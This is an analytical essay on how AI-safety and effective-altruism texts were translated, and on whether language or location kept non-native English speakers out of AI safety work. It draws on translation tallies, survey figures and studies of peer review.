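Open Philanthropy's call for translators, *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, listed 11 examples of web content to prioritise. They make a useful sample because the funder named them before anyone could know which would be translated. It chose them partly because many respondents to its survey said the texts had influenced them or introduced them to the ideas. Most of those respondents had presumably read the texts in English, so the list favoured texts that had already succeeded with English readers.

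Seven of the 11 concern AI risk or the reasoning behind it. The table lists their documented translations into German, Portuguese and Russian, languages whose translators have described their work in some detail.

| Priority text | German | Portuguese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sequences | – | – | many essays |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | – | at least begun | – |
| AI governance course | – | yes | – |
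| *The Most Important Century* | several essays | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | some articles | some articles | some articles |
| Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" | – | – | – |
| Robert Miles's videos on AI safety | – | – | – |
| Found | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

That makes seven out of 21, or a third. Without the German essays from *The Most Important Century*, which were still offline when the project's organiser described them, the share is six out of 21, or 29%. A dash means that no translation is documented, though one may still exist. The Portuguese volunteers' collection of almost 400 posts may well fill some of the gaps, so a third is a minimum. Spanish would probably have a higher share than any of the three, since Tlön's Spanish site has the whole *EA Handbook*, another text on the funder's list, and dozens of other well-known posts.

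The share also overstates how much has been translated, because a few articles count as much as a complete text. For example, the Spanish section of the list kept by 80,000 Hours includes only part 2 (whether one person can make a difference) and part 11 (how to get a job) of the organization's 2017 career guide.

### Four explanations for the gaps

The sample doesn't support the common explanation that web texts date too quickly to be worth translating. 80,000 Hours revises its advice often, yet it is the only entry with translations in all three languages. "Astronomical Waste", a short paper by Bostrom from 2003, has hardly dated. In it, he argues that each delay in settling the universe means that an enormous number of possible people will never exist, but that avoiding extinction matters far more than speed. Yet no translation into the three languages is documented, and Suhrkamp left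 the paper out of its German collection of Bostrom's essays.

A more plausible explanation is that texts stay in English because they depend on other texts. A course is largely a list of readings, so translating one means translating dozens of articles by different authors, each with its own copyright. *Translations the Portuguese experience* asks, "Can I be an AI expert if I only speak Portuguese?" and how much a small team would have to translate before a reader knew enough about a subject. Because their readers came from many backgrounds, the volunteer translators also kept returning to the foundations of what they called the "effective altruism tower", which left less time for more advanced material.

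Russian volunteers translated the Sequences, although those posts depend on one another at least as heavily as later forum arguments do. The Sequences are mostly by one author and have an order, so a team can translate them from the beginning and readers can follow. A forum argument from 2022 that assumes ten earlier posts by ten people has no such starting point.

A third explanation is that specialists read English. In a comment quoted in *Non-English language effective altruism (including a list of venues)*, Pablo Stafforini, who now directs Tlön, said that when he was considering outreach in Spanish, he feared English was so dominant among elites everywhere that anyone receptive to the ideas would probably speak it already. But he also pointed out that Spanish had the second-largest number of native speakers in the world and no EA websites until he made one. He went on to build the largest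 known collection of Spanish translations, so he evidently didn't find the worry decisive.

His worry applies well to technical papers and fairly well to courses, but badly to the Spanish list at 80,000 Hours, which includes the review of AI safety research as a career. Whoever included it thought a future researcher might want to read about the job in Spanish, which makes sense for a 17-year-old choosing a degree. The explanation is also partly self-fulfilling, because if the technical texts exist only in English, everyone who becomes a specialist will be able to read English, and translators will conclude that specialists don't need translations.

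The fourth explanation, that publishers buy books with proven English sales, can't be tested on the sample, because Open Philanthropy left books out. The evidence from books is mixed. Some publishers wait to see how the English edition sells, but publishers in eight languages had committed to Yudkowsky and Soares's book before the English edition went on sale. They must have relied on the authors' reputation, the subject or the sales pitch.

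Publishers don't need a local movement to translate a book. Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* was already widely translated when Stafforini found no organised effective altruism community in Spanish. Demand isn't always enough either. Rowling refused to let Eksmo sell *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

None of the four explains why 80,000 Hours did so much better than "Astronomical Waste" or Miles's videos. The most likely reason is that someone was managing its translations. 80,000 Hours collects them on one page, where it invites readers to report others or volunteer. A philosophy paper rarely has anyone to do that. Miles's videos also have less need of translation, since YouTube can translate subtitles automatically, and people who prefer to listen may be better served by a programme made in their own language. Tlön, for example, helped make *La bisagra de la historia*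 ("The Hinge of History"), a podcast of interviews with Spanish-speaking experts.

### Thirteen languages, and Dutch

The funder's 2022 call named 13 languages: French, Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, German, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Polish, Turkish, Persian and Arabic. One commenter was surprised to see no Indian language, given how many people speak Hindi. The reply was that the list did not exclude other languages and that applications for Hindi would be welcome. Another commenter suggested Mandarin, which has more than a billion speakers, and argued that influential Chinese readers could do a lot to reduce the risk from an AI race.

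The spreadsheet that Rose set up to coordinate translators had columns for the same 13 languages plus Norwegian and Serbian, but not for Chinese or Hindi, each of which has far more speakers than Norwegian and Serbian combined. Political caution probably explains the absence of Chinese, since the call warned that translation into some languages carried more risk, but it hardly explains the absence of Hindi. A simpler reason is that a funder can pay only the people who apply, and applicants come from places where a community already exists. In the early list of EA Facebook groups in *Non-English language effective altruism*, Czech and Bulgarian each had a group, while all the Indian languages shared one.

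Being left out mattered much less for Chinese than for Hindi, because Chinese had publishers, Concordia AI and the commercial media. Nobody has documented similar substitutes in Hindi, although Hindi did eventually receive a grant. Many of the Indians most likely to work on AI were educated in English, so publishers and volunteers may have thought a Hindi version unnecessary.

Most educated Dutch readers could have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in English, but a publisher still paid for a translation. A publisher needs only a few thousand buyers who find it tiring to read a whole book in English. A funder looking for new researchers cares more about whether people would miss the argument altogether without a translation, and Dutch readers usually wouldn't. Dutch was not among the 13 languages, though it has well over the five million speakers the funder asked for. But the funder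 did pay for Norwegian, so it can't have applied this reasoning consistently.

### *AI 2027* and the International AI Safety Report

People mostly retold *AI 2027* in other languages instead of translating it, although it was free, widely discussed and written for a general audience. Eight days after the scenario was published, *AI 2027 Forecast Explained* (Usagi-san, 2025) retold it on the Japanese site Zenn in a version meant to be very easy to understand. Further instalments and a podcast followed within days. Zenn now offers a machine translation of the post, so the Japanese retelling can also be read in English.

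Writers who retell a scenario in another language can choose which ending to include. *AI 2027* has two. In one, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee aligns its AI just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. Usagi-san wrote an article on each ending. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes two Chinese retellings that each covered only one. A video walkthrough covered the happier ending and told viewers to look up the other themselves. The blogger Liu Wei covered only the race, which made disaster look inevitable, although *AI 2027* had included a second ending to show that people could still choose. In Taiwan, where mainland censorship doesn't apply, a columnist summarised the scenario for the magazine Business Weekly three weeks after it came out.

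Apart from the little-read machine version in Chinese, full translations were slow to appear. Tlön was still preparing its Spanish, French and Italian versions in early 2026, at least ten months after publication. AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have arranged any translation at the start. Its *About Us* thanks dozens of people, including the website's builders and the writer who made the text more engaging, but no translators. It offers $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, but nothing for a translation. This is weak evidence, since a translator might be credited elsewhere. But AI Futures Project had tried out the scenario on researchers at American laboratories, congressional staff and journalists, and if it most wanted to persuade those readers, it didn't need translations.

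A hundred experts wrote *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first full edition of the report, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The British government published it in English on 29 January 2025. By 18 February, a week after the Paris summit at which the report was presented, the government had added the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the other official languages of the United Nations. The interim edition of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, also had its summary in Arabic.

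The choice of languages therefore seems to reflect diplomatic custom rather than sales, volunteer effort or any estimate of who could affect AI. Arabic was included, while German, Japanese and Korean were not, although Japan and Korea matter a great deal to the supply of chips. Ministers seldom read more than a summary, so it made sense to translate only that part. But an adviser who wants to check the evidence behind the summary still has to read the rest in English.

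### Were the critics translated too?

Trade publishers did not obviously favour the warnings. Ganascia's attack on the singularity and Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical book came out in Japanese, Sadin's book against Silicon Valley in Spanish, and Mühlhoff's in French. These are only four examples, and three are more about the power or products of technology companies than about whether a superintelligence would kill people. But they show that a critic with a saleable book can get it translated through trade publishers, as Bostrom did.

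Funded web translation was more one-sided. None of the 11 priorities in the 2022 call was a critique of AI risk or of effective altruism. A funder that believes in a cause has no duty to pay for translations of its opponents, many of whom could publish in newspapers that were out of reach for the movement's translators. Still, readers who relied on the free translations would have met the arguments mostly in the words of people who accepted them.

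Retellings of *AI 2027* sometimes did better because they included objections. AI Era's Chinese article ended by citing experts who thought the scenario unscientific, among them Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation. Liu Wei added that *AI 2027* neglected limits on energy and data, and compared its dates with more cautious forecasts. A full translation would have given Chinese readers the argument in more detail, but without these objections.

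## How far did English keep people out of the field?

People who had learned English at school lost a lot of time and some standing because they had to work in it, but money and location probably kept more of them out of AI safety. The leading conferences in machine learning, the neighbouring field, publish only in English, yet by 2023 most authors at one of them worked in countries whose students normally need an English test to enter an American university. By contrast, most known members of the EA community, which supplied many of AI safety's recruits, are still in English-speaking countries, and language alone can't explain that difference.

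English could have held people back in four ways. They might have missed the ideas entirely, read too slowly to keep up, had trouble writing and publishing, or had less influence in discussion.

### Finding the ideas

People who never came across AI risk don't answer community surveys, so the evidence is thin. One Brazilian in the EA community wrote that most of the Brazilian members they knew had found the movement through the original English sources, often while studying abroad, which takes money. The Portuguese texts helped these members connect with one another. English didn't stop them, but the writer probably knew few Brazilians who read no English.

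English was unlikely to keep machine learning researchers from reading about AI risk. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) points out that the 100 top-ranked computer science publications are all published only in English. Anyone who can follow the field can therefore also read a forum post. School pupils, officials and journalists were more likely to miss the ideas because of the language.

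People in some countries may just have joined later. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* had 2,078 respondents. Among countries with at least 25 of them, four of the five with the oldest respondents are mainly English-speaking, and the fifth is the Netherlands. Elsey and Moss suggest that English speakers discovered effective altruism earlier because most of its material was in English, and have aged since joining. This doesn't explain the Dutch respondents, who are older but haven't been involved for especially long. The movement's first groups were also in English-speaking countries, so the same pattern would appear if the ideas had spread from friend to friend.

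### Reading

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, measured the burden English places on people already working in a field. They surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, chosen to separate the effects of language and money. The table shows how many came from each country.

| English in the country | Lower-middle income | High income |
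|---|---|---|
| Low proficiency | Bangladesh 106, Nepal 82 | Japan 294 |
| Moderate proficiency | Bolivia 100, Ukraine 66 | Spain 108 |
| Official language | Nigeria 40 | Britain 112 |

Every respondent had published at least one paper in English as first author. They reported how long they had spent on the latest paper they read, the latest first draft they wrote and the latest talk they prepared. Non-native speakers also estimated how long the same work would have taken in their first language. The reading, writing and rejection figures below are for respondents with only one English paper.

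| | Native speakers | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a paper | baseline | 46.6% more | 90.8% more |
| Time to write a first draft | baseline | 50.6% more | 29.8% more |
| Time to prepare a talk | baseline | 93.7% more | 38.0% more |
| Had a paper rejected because of its English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Often or always asked to improve the English | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

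The non-native speakers estimated that they would read faster in their own language than the native speakers did in English, so they don't seem to be slow readers in general. Oddly, people from countries with moderate English proficiency took the longest to write and to prepare talks, perhaps because those with weaker English settle for a rougher draft.

The writing gap disappeared among experienced researchers. They may have improved with practice, but Amano and colleagues suspect that many who struggled had already left. Their sample also excludes anyone who gave up before publishing in English, so it probably understates the problem.

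The reading figures are the most applicable to AI safety, because newcomers are expected to read a lot. If a course sets two hours of reading a week for a native speaker, someone from a country with low English proficiency might need almost four. Amano and colleagues estimate that a doctoral student could spend up to 19 extra working days a year on reading. Forum posts may be even harder than scientific papers, because they are full of slang and in-jokes. However, the survey took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and few respondents used machine translation. Readers can now have a post translated in seconds, so the extra reading time has probably fallen a lot.

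The rejection figures apply less well to forums. No editor turns down a forum post because of its grammar, although readers can ignore it or vote it down.

### Writing and publishing

AI safety researchers who want an academic career still need conference papers. Lepp and Smith studied ICLR, a leading machine learning conference whose reviewers don't see the authors' names. They analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers from 2018 to 2024. Papers with more of their authors working in countries where English is less widely spoken got lower ratings and more criticism of their clarity. This held after Lepp and Smith accounted for what reviewers wrote about accuracy, novelty and other qualities.

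ChatGPT then let authors produce clean English with almost no effort. If grammar had been the main reason for the low ratings, most of the gap should have closed. Authors in China did catch up with everyone else, but for most other groups the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Lepp and Smith interviewed 14 people involved in the conference, and their answers suggest one reason. Reviewers who used to notice missing plurals now noticed a flowery style and words such as "delve", took them as signs of ChatGPT, and concluded that the author wasn't a native speaker. One laughed when she realised that she had held both bad grammar and using ChatGPT to fix it against authors. Another, who was from China, said he graded papers more harshly when he thought they came from there. The sample of 14 volunteers is too limited to show how common these judgements are.

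It is also possible that poor English caused few rejections. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports only a weak relation between readability and acceptance for submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2023.

Language models now do some of the reviewing, and they seem to penalize non-native-like English less than hesitant writing. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had a model rewrite 504 ICLR papers in native-like and non-native-like English while keeping the content the same. None of six AI reviewers scored the two versions significantly differently. But when the papers were rewritten to sound more or less confident, all six favored the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant version.

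This could still hurt non-native speakers, because earlier research found that they express doubt and certainty less precisely. The experiment didn't test how the models treat grammatical mistakes, since the non-native versions were grammatically correct. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same content lower when the abstract sounds non-native.

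Researchers may also face biased reviews for studying their own language. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a language model to detect bias in reviews at language-technology conferences, and found it in 0.37% of reviews of papers about English and 14.79% of reviews of papers about a single other language. This is a problem for Korean speakers who want to test whether a model behaves as safely in Korean as in English, since they are especially well placed to do that work.

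The best evidence that writing in English held people back comes from the change in output after language models made it easier. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints. After they started using language models, authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia produced 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. But names are a crude guide to language, and people may adopt the models just when they have more to publish. The analysis also left out the core AI subfields, so its findings may not apply to alignment research.

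Scientists outside English-speaking countries have also adopted these tools faster. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-generated sentences in their papers rose by about 6.6 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, compared with 4.6 in papers from English-speaking countries.

Suspicion of AI writing can hurt people who write without AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native speakers' essays after ChatGPT made the vocabulary sound more native. A forum that relied on such a detector would have turned away non-native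 speakers who had written their posts themselves.

### Speaking up

The language barrier is probably hardest to avoid in conversation, where nobody can proofread. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, about 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always avoided English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

The most detailed testimony from the EA community comes from an activist who organises an international conference and has a degree in English, but whose colleague still proofreads their posts. Before an interview with evaluators about the organisation, the activist took lessons to reduce their foreign accent so that it wouldn't count against their colleagues. The activist had never met a speaker who wasn't afraid of lecturing in a foreign language, and thought the fear had little to do with how good the speaker's English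 was.

The activist also cited an analysis of many studies in which listeners rated people with a standard accent almost a standard deviation higher than people without one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average speaker with a standard accent is rated higher than about four in five speakers without one. Listeners in such experiments can form an impression from a single word, so colleagues who have worked together for a year may care much less about accent. But a grantmaker or employer who decides after one interview is in much the same position as those listeners.

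The activist proposed giving non-native speakers more time in grant interviews and for written applications. The activist also wanted employers to check whether a job really needs native-level English, and native speakers to avoid slang and leave others room to talk. Readers also suggested interpreters at events and funding for researchers to write in their own language and have their work translated. Amano and colleagues want journals and universities to allow AI proofreading, and want anyone who judges researchers' output to take the language disadvantage into account.

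Extra interview time costs little and should be uncontroversial. Translating research into English would cost more, but it would help correct an imbalance. The grants described earlier paid for translation out of English, and none is known to have brought the work of a Japanese or Spanish critic to English readers.

### Where people live

No survey shows where everyone who works on AI safety lives, so the table uses the EA community as a proxy. It combines each country's share in the *EA Survey 2024* with a rough population figure. For the United States, for example, 34.4% of 2,078 is about 715 people, or 2.1 per million inhabitants.

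| Country | Share of respondents | Approximate number | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 715 | 2.1 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 281 | 4.1 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 145 | 1.7 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 121 | 6.7 |
| Canada | 4.8% | 100 | 2.4 |
| Australia | 3.9% | 81 | 3.0 |

Germany's rate is close to that of the United States, and the Dutch rate is about three times the American one. People evidently don't need to be native English speakers to take part, although most educated Dutch people read English very well.

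The low numbers from poorer countries are harder to attribute to language. Low- and middle-income countries together supplied about 7% of respondents. About half of those, some 70 people, were in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines, which have more than three billion inhabitants. English is an official language in India, the Philippines and much of Africa, where the survey also had few respondents or none. Tens of millions of people in these countries studied in English. Low incomes and a lack of local employers are better explanations.

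The survey is in English, so it undercounts the people English may have kept out. Amano and colleagues avoided this problem by translating their survey into five languages. Only 20 of the roughly 550 respondents to a LessWrong survey were in Russia, whereas the Russian community's national chat had more than 1,500 registered members in 2018. Many of those members were inactive or later emigrated, but the gap is still large. Undercounting is a weaker explanation for India, where most of the likely members could answer in English.

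The effective altruism community has become less geographically concentrated. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 31% of respondents lived outside the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Canada, up from 22% in 2018. By 2024 the share was about 36%, although Elsey and Moss think the change may have slowed or stopped after 2022. English remained the movement's main language throughout, so it didn't prevent the share from growing.

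Members in English-speaking countries aren't consistently more committed either. In 2024, 41% of British respondents were highly engaged, compared with 28% in the rest of Europe and 24% in the United States. Oxford, where the figure was 72%, accounts for part of the British lead. Living near the movement's offices may make people more committed, or committed people may move there. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that members outside the United States and Europe were the least engaged, and suggested that they had trouble taking part in the more demanding activities.

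### Jobs, visas and friends

The main training programmes are in the same few places. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, will again be based mainly in Berkeley and London for the cohort starting in January 2027, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. It covers housing and travel and pays a stipend, so accepted applicants need not turn down a place for lack of money. But they have to be willing to leave home for about three months, and often longer, because most fellows get extensions.

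*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that roughly half the fellows are international. People from abroad can therefore get in, but the figure may include fluent English speakers from countries such as Canada, so it doesn't show whether English kept anyone out.

Visas are another obstacle, even for people who speak fluent English. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers help with the J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors, and a job listing, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, names London as a fallback for people who can't get an American visa. The organisers evidently expect some fellows to have this problem, but there is no count of how many do.

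If members mostly bring in people they know, a movement that started in English-speaking cities could stay concentrated there without anyone meaning to exclude others. In the 2022 EA survey, 35.5% of respondents said they had made valuable new connections through a local group, 34.1% through a personal contact, and 26.2% through EA Global, the movement's main conference series.

Language is part of this explanation too, because people make friends more easily in a language they speak well. One Chinese researcher told Lepp and Smith that most new collaborators were Chinese because the researcher's friends were. Several other researchers hoped to work with native English speakers one day.

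One participant in the discussion *Non-English language effective altruism (including a list of venues)* welcomed groups outside the English-speaking world but thought their value was "not their language, but mostly their location". This person argued that online contact can't replace meeting people, and that career advice has to fit the local job market and education system. In Moscow, the group members who cared most about AI planned to move abroad even though they had Russian texts and Russian-speaking company, which supports the point about jobs.

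For technical researchers, then, location probably mattered more than language, since they needed English for their profession anyway. Language may matter more for officials and the general public, who need to come across the ideas but don't need a job in Berkeley.

### What a shared language made possible

A small field also gained a lot from using one language. If 600 people working on a problem all share a language, 179,700 pairs of them could argue, collaborate or find each other's mistakes. If they split into six language groups of 100, only 29,700 pairs remain, about a sixth as many. A researcher with an unusual idea might then have nobody to discuss it with.

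A shared language also let newcomers everywhere start from the same texts and use the same terms. The Polish argument over "alignment" shows how much work each new language creates before people can discuss the problem. Amano and colleagues, who want science to use more languages, accept that a common language has helped science advance.

The disadvantage is that people who all read the same few authors may share those authors' blind spots. Nishigaki's and Diéguez's objections are partly mistaken, but the field would have benefited from answering them, and few of its members could read them.

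A common language could favour native speakers less than it does now. The activist who took accent lessons observed that people who learned English as a foreign language often understand each other better than they understand the British or Americans, because learners use less slang. Native speakers could learn to use less slang too.

### How to separate language from location

The first step is to ask people for their first language. The published results of the *EA Survey 2024* don't break responses down this way. An employer's address is a poor substitute because, as *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) explains, a scholar in the United States may have learned English late in life, and a native speaker may work in a country where few people speak it.

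For the first time, the survey included a question about people's country of origin. If it also included one about first language, and the form were translated, researchers could compare native and non-native English speakers in London, and Portuguese speakers in London with those in São Paulo. This would be cheap, but people who move to London probably had better English and more ambition to begin with.

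A larger survey could compare countries that differ in English proficiency and income, as Amano and colleagues did, and also in whether they have any AI safety employers. It should include machine learning students in general, including those who looked into AI safety and gave up, because a survey of people already in the field would miss everyone the barriers had kept out.

Only an experiment could properly settle how far English kept people out of the field. A course provider could recruit people who live far from the main centres and don't speak English as a first language. It would randomly assign half of them to a course in their own language and half to the same course in English. It would also offer a random half of each group a funded placement in Berkeley or London, with help getting a visa. Two years later it would count how many people in each of the four resulting groups worked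 on AI safety.

If language is the main barrier, the translated course should raise the number whether or not people are offered a placement. If location is the main barrier, the placement should raise it whichever language people study in. An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% would require about 430 people on each side of a comparison, or about 860 in total, because everyone takes part in both comparisons. Testing whether the translated course helps only people who also get a placement would require several times as many.

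An early round of AGI Safety Fundamentals would have been far too small for this experiment, but BlueDot Impact could now reach enough people over several rounds. Funders would need to pay for the placements, which would be expensive. The experiment would still miss people who never hear of the course, but BlueDot Impact could test that separately by advertising the course in English in some randomly chosen cities and in the local language in others.
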